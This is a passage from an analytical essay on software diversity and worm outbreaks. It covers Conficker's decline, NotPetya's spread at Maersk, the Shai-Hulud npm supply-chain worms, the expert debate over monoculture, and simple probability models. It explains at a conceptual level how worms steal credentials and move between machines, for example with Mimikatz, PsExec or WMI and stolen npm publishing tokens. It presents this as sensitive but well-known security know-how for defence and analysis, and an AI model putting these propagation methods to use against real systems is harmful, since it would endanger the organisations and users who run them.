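Asghari and colleagues followed the outbreak through the domain records from February 2009 to September 2014. To reduce the error from changing addresses, they counted addresses per hour and compared trends instead of totals. In most of the 62 countries they studied, infections grew until around the end of 2010, about two years after the patch, and then fell at a fairly constant rate. The median decline was 37% a year, which halves the number of infections about every 18 months. In the countries with the slowest decline, it was about 23% a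 year. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

If the global total had kept falling by 37% a year, about 4,000 infected machines would remain in late 2026. At 23% a year, over 40,000 would remain. Both figures are extrapolations, and the lower one is probably too low because the machines that stay infected longest are the ones nobody maintains. eWeek's *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems* links the worm's survival to such old equipment.

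This decline is consistent with Microsoft's (2012) announcement that quarterly detections of Conficker had risen by more than 225% since the beginning of 2009, with detections on 1.7 million systems in the last quarter of 2011. A detection can be a blocked attack on a healthy machine, and one infected computer can cause many detections, so detections can rise while the number of infected machines falls.

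Guessing passwords probably helped the worm persist inside organizations. Microsoft (2012) reports that its researchers found Conficker significantly more often on computers joined to an organization's central login system than on other computers. In such a network, one infected machine that the staff missed could reinfect machines they had cleaned and patched, if those machines' passwords were on the worm's list. Most of the addresses that Asghari and colleagues recorded belonged to consumer Internet providers, but the two findings are compatible because a whole company can appear on the Internet as a single address.

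Countries with national cleanup campaigns, in which industry or government notified the owners of infected machines, did not recover visibly faster than other countries. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said that the campaigns had passed Conficker data to Internet providers, but the providers may have thought an abandoned worm not worth the cost of contacting customers. Infected machines were still a risk, because other malware could get in the same way Conficker had. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a newer and more serious threat, also appeared in the Conficker records.

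### The limit that remained

Like Nimda, every variant of Conficker ran only on Windows. The extra vectors made differences in patching less protective, but they did not let the worm infect other operating systems.

About 97% of the addresses in SRI's census belonged to machines running Windows XP, and less than 1% to machines running Vista, although the exploit could affect both. Asghari and colleagues found that countries where a larger share of computers ran XP or Vista in January 2010 tended to have more infections per broadband subscriber at the peak, with a correlation of 0.55. This is some evidence that a mix of operating systems and versions reduced the number of infections, though countries that had moved to newer systems may also have maintained their computers better. Large differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for the share of XP and Vista, and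 countries with more developed computing and Internet infrastructure had fewer infections per vulnerable user.

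## NotPetya and later worms that spread with stolen credentials

NotPetya used stolen logins, so a strong password was no help against it, though one had been enough to defeat Conficker's list of common passwords. The US government later attributed NotPetya to the Russian military. Its main target was Ukraine, but it did some of its worst damage to companies based elsewhere.

### How NotPetya spread

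NotPetya reached its first victims through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian program for filing tax returns. About a million businesses used the program, according to Steinberg, Stepan and Neary's *NotPetya* (2021), a Columbia University case study. CISA traced the attackers' access to M.E.Doc's development systems back to April 14, 2017. An M.E.Doc update released on June 22 contained the attackers' back door, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), written for the US Department of Energy. Microsoft recorded the M.E.Doc updater starting the worm at around 10:30 GMT on June 27.

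Customers' machines accepted the update because it came from the program's real supplier. The attack thus exploited trust from its first step, which no Windows patch could have prevented.

In a lab, Microsoft security researcher Igal Gofman watched NotPetya search for other machines from the first one it infected. It retrieved a list of known workstations and servers from the network, then checked which machines accepted file-sharing connections. From a domain controller, a server that checks logins for a whole organization, it could also obtain the network's address ranges and the machines in each one. NotPetya could therefore find targets in the organization's own records instead of guessing most of them, as Conficker had to.

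NotPetya then stole logins. On machines where it had administrator rights, it ran a modified version of Mimikatz, a tool that a French programmer had written in 2011 to show that Windows kept recoverable passwords in memory. It also searched for saved remote desktop logins. In Gofman's tests, the worm tried only two accounts from each machine, the one it was running under and that of the last other user in memory. Two could be enough because a single administrator's login might open every machine in the company.

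Once the worm had a working login, it copied itself to another machine through ordinary file sharing and ran the copy with PsExec or WMI, two Windows administration tools. Researchers at the security company Arbor Networks, cited in Help Net Security's *NotPetya outbreak*, pointed out that many companies would neither block nor notice this activity because their own administrators worked the same way.

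CISA recommended blocking PsExec and restricting WMI, but Microsoft advised organizations to concentrate on protecting logins instead, because an attacker with a valid login can switch to another tool and IT staff need at least one such tool to do their jobs. Microsoft's argument is convincing for attacks in general, but NotPetya could not switch tools, so blocking both would have stopped it from spreading this way.

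If the stolen logins failed on a machine, NotPetya tried EternalBlue or EternalRomance, which worked only if the machine lacked the March patch. An infected machine kept attacking others for ten minutes to an hour. It then restarted and showed a false message about disk repairs while the worm encrypted its files. A ransom note followed, but paying would not have recovered the data because the worm had no working way to match a payment to a victim's key.

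### One exposed machine in a patched network

NotPetya could infect far more machines by combining software exploits with stolen credentials than by using either alone. Suppose a company has 1,000 computers, and the worm arrives on an accountant's PC that holds no login valid on any other machine. One old file server lacks the patch for the flaws NotPetya exploits, and an administrator whose login works everywhere is signed in to it. The worm could use an exploit to infect the server, then steal the administrator's login and use it to spread to the other computers.

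NotPetya would enter the server with an exploit, copy the administrator's login there and use it to enter the other 998 machines. It would infect all 1,000 of the company's computers even though 99.9% of them were patched. A worm with only the exploits would stop after infecting the accountant's PC and the server, while one with only stolen logins would never leave the PC.

The old server is unnecessary if the administrator signs in to the first infected machine. Ryan O'Leary of WhiteHat Security told Help Net Security that the worm could spread from an infected administrator's laptop to patched servers. The number of unpatched machines is therefore a poor guide to a network's exposure. Exposure depends more on which logins are available on the machines an attacker can enter first, and how many other machines accept those logins.

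### How much of the spread came from stolen logins

In February 2018, Microsoft reported that most of the spread "in the attacks we investigated" came from impersonation rather than exploits. Impersonation was its term for acting as a user whose login or active session the worm had taken over. The report gives no percentage for either method, nor the number of attacks, organizations or machines it covers. CISA also judged credential theft the most effective method "in most cases", but gave no figures.

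The finding is credible as a ranking, but it may not apply equally to all victims. The organizations that Microsoft investigated were probably larger than average and more likely to manage their logins centrally, which would have made stolen logins more useful to the worm.

Microsoft thought the exploits had played the smaller part because many organizations had rushed to install the patch after WannaCry, a worm that used EternalBlue in May 2017. Gofman's account of the order of attack suggests a second reason. If the worm tried logins first, a machine open to both methods would normally fall to a login, and investigators would record it as impersonation. Microsoft's result therefore doesn't show how many of the machines recorded this way also lacked the patch. Measuring the effect of patching would require knowing how many of the machines that resisted the logins then fell to an exploit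 and how many survived it.

### Damage worldwide and at Maersk

Nobody has a reliable count of the machines NotPetya infected. Microsoft initially reported that more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine encountered the worm and that there were infections in 64 other countries. Idaho National Laboratory puts Ukraine's share of reported infections at 75%. Together, these figures would imply about 17,000 machines worldwide, but a single Danish company lost more than twice that many. Both figures probably come from early or partial reports.

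The usual estimate of NotPetya's total damage, $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment. Steinberg and colleagues list losses of $870 million at the drug company Merck, $400 million at FedEx and nearly $190 million at the snack maker Mondelēz.

Maersk, the Danish shipping company, is the best-documented victim. It managed 76 ports and nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. The worm arrived on a server in Ukraine that ran M.E.Doc. In Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief* (2019), Adam Banks, who ran the company's technology, said that Maersk had patched its machines against EternalBlue. But the day before the attack, a domain administrator had signed in to the M.E.Doc server to inventory it, which gave the worm a login that worked across the company's Windows network. By Banks's account, the worm "basically ran out of things to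 infect" within seven minutes, after infecting 55,000 user computers and 7,000 servers.

Banks said the administrator had logged off, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's finding that NotPetya could take over only accounts with an active session. Perhaps the administrator's credentials were still in the server's memory the next day, or the server had saved them.

Steinberg and colleagues report that some Maersk servers had been running Windows 2000, which Microsoft no longer supported, and that IT managers had warned about both the company's patching and its weak network segmentation. Segmentation divides a network into parts that cannot connect freely to one another. Maersk had budgeted for a redesign but never carried it out, and the executives' pay did not depend on it. Because the worm had a domain administrator's login, the patches probably made little difference, but better segmentation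 might have kept it inside the Ukrainian office.

Maersk's executives have given different totals for the computers affected. Banks said in 2019 that the worm had destroyed 49,000 laptops and about 3,500 of the company's 6,200 servers, although he also put the number of infected servers at 7,000. SecurityWeek reported that the chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the company had reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. Security chief Andy Powell gave figures of more than 40,000 user machines and 3,000 servers in Riviera's *Maersk's chief information security officer shares how the company changed*. The totals are similar in scale and may differ because the executives were variously counting infected, destroyed or reinstalled machines.

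The cost is less certain. In August 2017, Maersk told investors to expect a loss of $200 million to $300 million, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations" (2017). In 2019, Banks put the cost at $350 million, of which Idaho National Laboratory attributes $30 million to recovery. In 2025, he put the cost of the attack and recovery at $700 million, excluding lost revenue, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier breakdown. The figure given to investors is the safest of the three, although Maersk published it before all the costs were known.

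### What survived at Maersk, and why

Some of Maersk's systems survived because they did not run Windows. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) reports that Banks told a conference audience the worm had not infected the company's Linux machines, mainframes or storage network. His account is first-hand, though he gave it eight years after the event, and it agrees with CISA's alert, which lists only Windows as affected. Deloitte, a consulting firm that helped with the recovery, likewise wrote that the malware had destroyed all of Maersk's "Windows computer capability". This is a slight exaggeration, because 8 of the 3,492 computers at the Copenhagen office still worked. The evidence supports the general claim that NotPetya infected only Windows hosts.

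These differences helped Maersk, which could still restore data from its backups. But an uninfected system can be useless if it depends on an infected one. The index of Maersk's backups was on an infected server, so staff had the data without the usual means of finding it. Microsoft describes a similar problem at other victims. Their cloud email was working, but employees could not sign in because the service relied on the company's own login servers, which were down.

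Maersk had about 150 Windows domain controllers, each designed to be restored from the others if it failed. NotPetya wiped out all of them except one, which a power cut had taken offline. Banks places this server in Lagos, Nigeria, while Steinberg and colleagues place it in Ghana and write that an employee carried the drive to Nigeria for the onward flight to Britain. Either way, it was the same kind of machine as the ones Maersk lost, and it would almost certainly have been infected if it had been connected. Banks estimated that it shortened the recovery by as much as four weeks.

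Maersk's 150 domain controllers protected it well against hardware failures, which rarely strike many machines at once, but gave little protection against a worm that could enter every copy in the same few minutes. Banks later recommended keeping at least one backup disconnected from the network, so that recovery would not depend on luck, as Maersk's had.

Customers also escaped, even those whose systems connected to Maersk's. The company's container business said this was because the worm could not spread between networks, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Maersk Line* (2017). That claim is too general, because CISA warned that any Windows system sharing a network with an affected organization was at risk. A narrower explanation is that customers' machines neither accepted Maersk's administrator logins nor appeared in the address lists the worm used. Many of these customers must have run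 Windows too, so different operating systems cannot explain their escape.

### Shai-Hulud and its successors

NotPetya's makers broke into one software supplier and used its updates to reach the supplier's customers. Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared in September 2025, automated that step, so an infected customer could pass the worm on through its own software. It spread through npm, the world's largest registry of JavaScript packages, which are pieces of ready-made code that developers include in their own programs. Many packages also include other packages.

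According to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), the Shai-Hulud worm searched a developer's machine for stored credentials, including keys for cloud services and for GitHub, a site where developers keep their code. It then signed in to npm as that developer, added its own code to the developer's other packages and published the new versions. Anyone who installed one of those versions could become the next victim. CISA describes no software flaw in this cycle, which makes Shai-Hulud a purer example of a trust attack than NotPetya.

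Shai-Hulud fits the definition of a worm a little loosely, since somebody has to install the infected package. But installation is often automatic, because companies' build servers download the packages a program needs every time they build it.

A second wave followed in November. Microsoft's dates for its files, reproduced by Berrueta (2026), in *Shai Hulud Software Supply Chain Attack*, run from November 24 to December 1, 2025. Several more campaigns appeared in 2026:

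| Campaign | Packages | Origin of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | Over 500 | CISA, citing security companies |
| Second wave, November 2025 | Hundreds | BeyondMachines |
| SANDWORM_MODE, February 2026 | 19 | Socket |
| Wave of May 19, 2026 | 323 (639 versions) | Socket and others |
| ChainDrop, August 2026 | 444 (1,381 versions) | Aikido |
| Reappearance, September 2026 | 4 | Aikido |

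The only official number is CISA's, and it is based on reports from two security companies. The November figure is the weakest. BeyondMachines, a security news site, names packages from the software companies Zapier, PostHog and Postman and refers to "hundreds" of others. The security companies Socket and Aikido examined the packages themselves.

The rows are not fully comparable. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) reports that two accounts uploaded imitations of popular packages in the February campaign. The 19 packages were therefore bait that the attackers had prepared, and do not include any packages the worm infected afterwards. Researchers could not say whether the original authors or imitators were behind the campaign.

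Headlines have also reported versions as packages. The figure in TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Hulud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages* (2026) comes from the 639 versions published within one hour on May 19, which belonged to only 323 packages. None of the counts measures infected computers. The packages in the ChainDrop campaign normally had more than two billion downloads a month in total, according to ITPro's *'Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again'*, but nobody knows how many downloads delivered an infected version.

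TeamPCP, the group behind the worm, published its source code in May 2026, and copies remained after GitHub removed the original, so further variants are likely. In September, Aikido found four packages containing the same malicious file as the May wave. ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* reports that the packages had passed npm's new automatic scan, although security companies had known about the file for months.

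#### Did the operating system matter?

Operating system diversity probably mattered little, but the evidence is indirect. CISA's alert doesn't break down infections by operating system, and neither does a count of infected packages. The February worm searched for data from Apple's Notes and Messages programs and also recognized several automated build services, many of which run Linux. The November worm installed Bun, which runs JavaScript on Windows, macOS and Linux, evidently to avoid relying on software already on the victim's machine. These details suggest that the attackers wanted to reach several kinds of system, but don't prove that the worms worked equally well on all of them.

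A better reason to expect little protection from host diversity is that npm accepts a valid publishing credential from any machine. If half of a company's developers used Macs and half used Windows, both groups would still install the same packages, and the worm could publish from either type of computer.

Other differences between hosts did matter. The worm could not reach a computer on which nobody installed npm packages, whatever its operating system. A developer without publishing rights could lose data but could not infect any packages on npm. Package versions mattered too, and CISA advised developers to stay with releases from before September 16, 2025, contrary to the usual advice to update quickly. Quick updates protect against exploits for known flaws, but they also deliver a poisoned update sooner, as M.E.Doc's customers had found.

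### What limits a trust attack

A worm can spread by a trust attack only if the next machine accepts the stolen credential and then runs the worm's program. Differences in operating system mainly affect the second condition. Even if a stolen login worked on a Linux server, NotPetya had no program that could run there, which preserved part of Maersk's infrastructure.

Attackers can remove that limit with moderate effort. The Morris worm carried a compiled copy for each of two machine types, and Shai-Hulud used a language that runs on every common system. In both cases the extra work was ordinary programming, which is usually easier than finding a new exploit for each additional system. A mix of operating systems is therefore probably a weaker obstacle to a trust attack than to a technology attack, even though it worked well against NotPetya.

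The first condition depends on how many machines or packages each credential gives access to. Banks guessed that if Maersk had granted administrator rights only for limited periods and specific tasks, NotPetya would have affected 400 to 500 machines instead of 55,000, a reduction of more than 99% with the same operating systems and patches. This is one executive's guess, made after he had adopted the policy he was recommending, but the May 2026 wave on npm is consistent with it. That wave began with one compromised maintainer account that could publish hundreds of packages. An account limited to a single package would have given the worm only that package to infect.

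## The dispute among security experts over diversity

Security experts had been arguing about diversity for twenty years before NotPetya. Supporters warned that on similar machines, one attack could disable nearly every computer at once. Critics answered that diversity costs money and gives intruders more ways into a network. Both sides had a good point, because they were often talking about different kinds of harm.

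### The case for diversity

In 1997, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley of the University of New Mexico made an early technical case for diversity in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*. They argued that computers were far more alike than they needed to be. Manufacturers copied one design many times, so an attack written for one machine would probably work on thousands. If attackers had to adapt their work to each machine, most machines would not be worth the effort, and the owners of the few valuable ones could pay for stronger protection.

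Forrest and colleagues proposed automatically varying the copies of a single program, in ways its users would not notice, rather than buying from many vendors. A programming language specifies what a program must do but leaves many details open, such as where in memory the program keeps its data. Software tools usually settle these details the same way every time, and many exploits rely on that. Under the proposal, the tools would choose at random for each copy.

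They tested the idea on lpr, a Linux printing program with a known flaw that let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. The exploit overflowed a fixed-size space in memory, as the Morris worm's finger attack had. The researchers changed the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, so that it added 8 to 64 bytes of padding to such spaces. The exploit then missed the address it had to overwrite. Two other programs compiled this way showed no meaningful loss of speed.

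This was one demonstration against one simple attack. The padding came in only eight sizes, so an attacker who knew about it would have had few to try. Forrest and colleagues also acknowledged that randomization could not fix flaws in what a program is written to do. Sendmail's debugging option, for example, would have run the Morris worm's commands under any memory layout.

The argument reached a wider public in September 2003, when seven security specialists applied it to Microsoft. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They distinguished two ways of preparing for failure, redundancy and diversity. Redundancy, which means keeping spare copies, works well against random faults but does little against what they called cascade failure, in which an attack spreads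 from machine to machine through a weakness they share. Maersk's 150 domain controllers later failed this way. Geer and colleagues thought that only a mix of different systems could protect against cascades, and proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

Limiting each operating system to 50% of machines would stop a worm that can enter only one system from infecting more than half of them. Bradner (2004) extended this reasoning to ten vendors who shared no code, where a new flaw in one operating system would endanger only about 10% of an organization's machines. But Geer and colleagues overstated the case when they claimed that their 50% limit would make the risk of monoculture moot, since a worm with an exploit for each system could still infect every machine.

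Geer and his co-authors knew that attackers combined exploits, and gave Nimda as their example. Geer cited Nimda again in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), where he warned that professional attackers were waiting for "the next Nimda, with its multi-vector propagation" and called platform diversity the only answer. Nimda only partly supports that claim. A second operating system would have stopped it, but the sadmind/IIS worm had already attacked two operating systems.

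### The objections

Marcus Ranum, a security specialist who had turned down friends' invitation to help write the 2003 paper, was among the first to object. On a mailing list that October, he called it "a political document masquerading as a technical document". Its publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had indeed warned against Microsoft's dominance during the antitrust case of the 1990s, but it said the specialists had reached their conclusions independently.

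Ranum's technical objection was that Windows computers were less alike than the word "monoculture" implied. In a later version of the argument, summarized by the security blog Securosis, he pointed out that owners install patches at different rates and that some systems are only loosely connected to others. The blogger cdevers (2004), who took notes at a public debate on the question, recorded the reply that Ranum put too much faith in the diversity of Windows software. The worms support both positions. Differences in patching protected many machines from Code Red and from Conficker's first version, but Nimda and Conficker's second version could get around these differences by using another vector.

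Other critics focused on cost. Ranum (2005) wrote that administration becomes far more expensive as systems become more varied. Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft, replying to Geer in *Monoculture*, compared companies to airlines, which do not buy many types of aircraft just to prevent a design defect from grounding the whole fleet. The software developer Mike Gunderloy extended the objection to security in ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument*. He doubted that a company's staff could protect eight different web servers and five databases better than one of each.

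He also argued that popularity alone did not explain the worm attacks on Microsoft's products, since equally common programs such as sendmail had not suffered similar attacks. Sendmail was a poor example, because the Morris worm had used it to enter two types of machine.

After the Slammer worm disrupted Continental Airlines in 2003, the airline's security staff considered adding other systems. Andre Gold, who directed information security there, said in eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) that the decision "came down to economics", because each additional system would have required its own specialists.

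#### Schneier's change of mind

Bruce Schneier, one of the seven people who wrote the 2003 paper, told eWeek in 2006 that the danger had grown since then. By 2010, however, he had identified three flaws in the argument.

He first made the same point as Ranum, that computers running the same software still differ in their patches, settings and networks. His example was the Storm worm, which affected between 1 million and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1%. This figure does not distinguish machines that resisted the worm from machines it never reached.

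The second flaw was the neglect of cost. Schneier expected a company running half Windows and half Linux to need more expertise, though not twice as much. He thought one operating system secured by experts would be far safer than two managed by people who knew each less well.

Finally, Schneier argued that a company could achieve only a little diversity. South American potato farmers grew hundreds of varieties, whereas a company might manage two operating systems, and he wrote that "two is little better than one". He added that a mixed network is less secure, because a network is roughly as secure as its weakest component and an attacker can enter through any kind of machine in it. He still considered monoculture dangerous, but he now thought it more important to protect the systems people already had.

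Securosis added that in a world of smaller software companies, programs would still contain familiar types of error, such as accepting too much data. This is true, but two programs with the same type of error do not necessarily share a flaw, so an attacker would usually have to write a separate exploit for each. Securosis agreed that this would take more time and effort.

### The Air Force workshop

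In October 2007, 18 speakers from universities and industry met at a workshop to discuss the US Air Force's plan to install almost exactly the same software on all its new desktop computers, which worried some security experts. Birman and Schneider, who reported on the workshop, recommended that the Air Force go ahead, but only if it added defenses against the attacks that uniformity would make worse. They reached this recommendation by considering configuration, technology and trust attacks separately.

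The participants favored uniformity as a defense against configuration attacks. Specialists can take great care over a single setup and then lock it, while the machines in a varied network are very unlikely to all be set up correctly. But any mistake the specialists make will be on every machine. The participants had no data on how common each class of attack was, but they believed that configuration errors were the main problem and suggested that the National Security Agency could check.

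Technology attacks, however, are more dangerous in a monoculture, and Birman and Schneider expected attackers to turn to them once the easy configuration mistakes were gone. Their remedy was automated diversity of the kind Forrest and colleagues had proposed. Microsoft had recently built one form of it into Windows Vista, which placed important data at unpredictable positions in memory. Geer told eWeek that he considered this "total vindication". The workshop report recommended that the Air Force move quickly from Windows XP to Vista and press for similar protection in other programs.

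Automated diversity also has limits. An exploit that expects the wrong memory layout usually crashes the program instead of taking control of it. This protects the data, but losing the program could be serious for a military that depends on its computers during combat. Some attempts may still succeed by luck, and the record of a crash might reveal the secret layout to the attacker. Automated diversity also does nothing against a guessed password, the method Conficker added a year later. Even so, *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) called a monoculture with automated diversity "a very sensible defense".

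Their conclusion about trust attacks was the least favorable to a mix of vendors. Organizations often group computers into enclaves, whose members trust one another more than they trust outsiders. If an attacker can use any member to take over the rest, the attacker needs a flaw in only one. Diversity helps the attacker in this case because a mixed enclave contains more kinds of flaws to choose from.

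#### Standards as a monoculture

The workshop warned that a common standard is itself a kind of monoculture. The warning applied particularly to email that people read in a web browser. The standards behind such email let a message load and run programs, so it could become a target on every operating system. Automated diversity does not remove this danger, because the standard itself permits it.

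This complicates the 2003 proposal, because Geer and colleagues wanted to combine their 50% limit with a requirement that competing systems work together through common standards. A mixed network would hardly function without such standards, and Schneier noted in 2010 that computers need common formats and protocols to communicate at all. Birman and Schneider did not think the Air Force could ban these technologies, and advised it instead to adopt them cautiously and find better ways of isolating downloaded programs from the rest of the computer.

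A similar problem can arise beneath the operating system. Many organizations run several virtual servers on one physical machine, using a program called a virtual machine manager. An attacker who takes control of that program controls all the servers it runs, even if each has a different operating system.

### One kind of system against four

A small calculation shows how the two sides could disagree without either making a mistake. Suppose a company can run all its computers on one kind of system or divide them equally among four kinds. Each kind has an independent 10% chance of containing a flaw that a worm can exploit. If a kind has such a flaw, the company loses every computer of that kind.

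If the company runs one kind of system, it has a 10% chance of losing every computer. If it runs four kinds, it loses every computer only if all four are flawed, and the chance of that is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. The chance that none is flawed is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so there is about a 34% chance that the worm can enter at least one kind. The expected share of computers lost is 10% in both cases, because each computer still has a 10% chance of running a flawed system.

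| | One kind | Two kinds | Four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the worm gets in anywhere | 10% | 19% | 34% |
| **If machines do not trust one another** | | | |
| Chance of losing everything | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Chance of losing at least half | 10% | 19% | 5% |
| Expected share lost | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **If one fallen machine can take the rest** | | | |
| Chance of losing everything | 10% | 19% | 34% |
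| Expected share lost | 10% | 19% | 34% |

Geer and colleagues were mainly worried about losing every computer at once, which is a thousand times less likely with four kinds of computer than with one. Schneier's remark about the weakest component concerns the chance of at least one break-in, which more than triples with four kinds. The more important risk depends on the organization. A hospital that can treat patients as long as some computers work should worry most about total loss. A company that keeps the same customer records on every computer may suffer almost as much from one break-in as from a hundred.

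The table also shows when Schneier was right that two kinds are little better than one. A second kind reduces the chance of losing every computer from 10% to 1%. But if a company cannot operate with half its computers down, adding a second kind nearly doubles the risk that it will have to stop operating.

Geer later used an example from biology to distinguish the chance of infection from the damage it does. In acmqueue's *The Evolution of Security*, he described an experiment comparing honeybee colonies whose queen had mated with a single male with colonies whose queen had mated with several, which made the workers more varied. Both types of colony were equally likely to become infected, but more workers survived in the varied ones. Diversity therefore reduced the bees' losses, whereas the average loss in the computer example stays at 10% however many kinds of computer there are. Whether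 computer networks can gain in the same way as the bees is an open question, and Geer called the comparison speculative.

The example leaves out the critics' point that several systems are harder to manage than one. If the staff manage four systems less well, each might have a 15% chance of being flawed instead of 10%. The expected loss then rises to 15%, though the chance of losing everything is still only 0.05%. The assumption that flaws are independent matters more. If the four systems share every flaw, the chance of total loss is 10% again.

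### Limiting trust between machines

The last two rows of the table describe the workshop's enclave. If any compromised machine can take over all the others, a single break-in anywhere leads to the loss of every machine, and adding three more kinds of system raises the chance of that from 10% to 34%. NotPetya spread from machine to machine this way, but only among Windows computers. A worm that could also run on Linux would be closer to the example.

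In *monoculture on the back of the envelope* (2005), Geer had used the same formula to argue against monoculture. He assumed that an infection that enters a company spreads to every computer in it. If each of y computers has an independent chance x of bringing an infection in, the chance that all of them are infected is 1 − (1 − x)ʸ. In a company with 5,000 computers, this chance reaches 50% when x is only about 1 in 7,200. Geer blamed identical software for the spread, but the formula is the same if the infection spreads through an administrator's login that works on several operating systems, in which case different software would not help.

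Supporters of diversity can blame the trust between machines rather than the mix of systems. Birman and Schneider recommended redesigning enclaves on the principle of least privilege, giving each person, program and machine only the access it needs. An intruder on one machine would then need another flaw to enter a machine of a different kind. If the company removed all misplaced trust, the chance of total loss with four kinds of machine would return to 0.01%.

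No real company will remove all of this trust, but the example suggests how much removal is enough. If one break-in in twenty spreads to the whole company, the chance of total loss is about 1.7% with four kinds, compared with 10% for one kind. The four kinds lose this advantage if more than about 29% of break-ins spread everywhere. Any remaining trust keeps the average loss above 10%, and it is about 11% when one break-in in twenty spreads.

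Limiting trust also helps in a uniform network, but it does not stop a worm with an exploit for the one system in use. A company that wants to survive both trust attacks and technology attacks therefore needs diverse software as well as limits on trust. Birman and Schneider warned in 2008 that limiting trust would be difficult because there was no ready-made defense against trust attacks.

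## Models of several exploits against several kinds of host

The comparison of one kind of system with four left out the number of exploits the attacker needs. A worm that enters four kinds of system may take four times as much work to write as a worm that enters one, or hardly any extra work if a single exploit works on all four.

### The reach of a three-vector worm

Suppose a worm has three vectors that can infect 30%, 40% and 50% of Windows computers. These figures add up to 120%, so some computers must be vulnerable to more than one vector. The worm's reach depends on how much the three groups overlap.

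If the vectors are independent, a computer that resists one is no more likely than any other to resist the next. Suppose 70% of computers resist the first vector, 60% of those resist the second, and 50% of those resist the third. Then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21% of computers resist all three, so the worm's reach is 79%.

If the groups are nested, every computer open to a smaller vector is also open to the larger ones, and the reach is only 50%. This could happen if the same neglected computers had missing patches, weak passwords and open shares. Real populations probably fall between the two cases, because an owner who neglects one precaution is likely to neglect others.

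The overlap also limits what a defender gains by closing one vector. In the independent case, patching the 50% vector everywhere lowers the reach from 79% to 58%. The patch protects only 21% of the computers, because the other 29% that were vulnerable to that vector are also vulnerable to at least one of the remaining two.

Suppose that Windows runs on only a quarter of all computers. If the worm can run only on Windows, its reach is a quarter of 79%, or about 20%. But if the 50% vector works on every system, and the worm carries a program that can run on each of them, the worm can also infect half of the other computers. Its reach is then 0.25 × 79% + 0.75 × 50%, or about 57%.

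| Population and vectors | Reach | Reach after the 50% vector is closed |
|---|---|---|
| All Windows, independent vectors | 79% | 58% |
| All Windows, nested vectors | 50% | 40% |
| A quarter Windows, worm needs Windows, independent vectors | 20% | 14.5% |
| A quarter Windows, 50% vector works on every system, independent vectors | 57% | 14.5% |

An attacker could also get a reach of 57% without a flaw common to all the systems. If three other systems shared the remaining three quarters of the computers, one exploit for each system would be enough, provided that it opened half of that system's computers. The worm would then have six vectors instead of three, and its author would have to find or buy three more exploits. The defender would also need more patches, probably from different software makers.

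Diversity can therefore fail if the attacker has exploits for the variants in use, as with a multi-vector worm. It can also fail if the variants share a flaw, which is how an attack on one AI model can transfer to another.

An outbreak's reach, the number of computers finally infected, is difficult to estimate from its early days. In the independent example, 35% of Windows computers are open to at least two vectors, and these would tend to be infected first. *Initial growth rates of malware epidemics fail to predict their reach* (2020) describes this effect in records of real malware. The most susceptible computers ran out as each outbreak grew, so projections from its early growth overestimated its reach.

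### A simulated network with many variants

*Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues, 2021) simulated an attack on a company network of three servers and 2,000 office computers, each of the latter with a browser, an email program, a file-sharing program and a word processor. The study varied the number of independently written implementations of each program and measured the share of applications and operating systems that the attacker compromised, averaged over 100 runs.

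The simulated attacker begins outside the network and enters through an Internet-facing server or by tricking an employee. It then tries to take over the operating system and move to other computers. Each variant has a set probability of containing a flaw, 0.2 in most experiments. The attacker's capability is the share of these flaws it has exploits for.

#### An attacker with every exploit

When the attacker had an exploit for every flaw, using ten variants of each program gave almost the same result as using one. Each computer had a 20% chance of running a flawed variant in both cases, so the average number of vulnerable computers stayed the same, as it did in the earlier comparison of one kind of system with four.

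Adding variants of a program forces the attacker to use more exploits. A program with ten variants contains two flaws on average, compared with 0.2 for a single variant, and each flaw needs its own exploit. When Chen and colleagues simulated a network with two operating systems, increasing the number of variants of each from one to ten meant that the attacker needed almost ten times as many exploits to do the same damage. This helps the defender if exploits are expensive, but not if the attacker already has them.

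Diversity also made the damage rise gradually with the attacker's capability, whereas in a uniform network one more exploit could suddenly expose a large share of the computers. Although the average loss stayed the same, this difference fits Geer and colleagues' concern about losing everything at once.

#### An attacker with two exploits per program

In another experiment, the attacker had only two exploits for each program. Increasing the number of variants, N, to 10 did not significantly reduce the damage, because ten variants contain only two flaws on average and the attacker could exploit both. Beyond ten variants, the attacker could not exploit some of the flaws, and the damage fell.

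A simple calculation for one program shows why these gains shrink. Suppose the program has N variants, each run by the same number of computers, a fifth of the variants are flawed, and every flaw needs its own exploit. An attacker with two exploits can then enter at most two variants, so when N is above 10, the attacker can reach 2/N of the computers.

| Variants (N) | Flawed variants | Share of computers open to attack |
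|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 20 | 4 | 10% |
| 60 | 12 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 20 | 2% |

Going from 20 variants to 60 protects another 6.7% of computers, but going from 60 to 100 protects only 1.3% more. In the simulation, security also improved faster between 20 and 60 variants than between 60 and 100. No company could buy 20 independently written operating systems, so having this many variants is realistic only if they are created automatically, as Forrest and colleagues proposed.

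#### The 39% reduction

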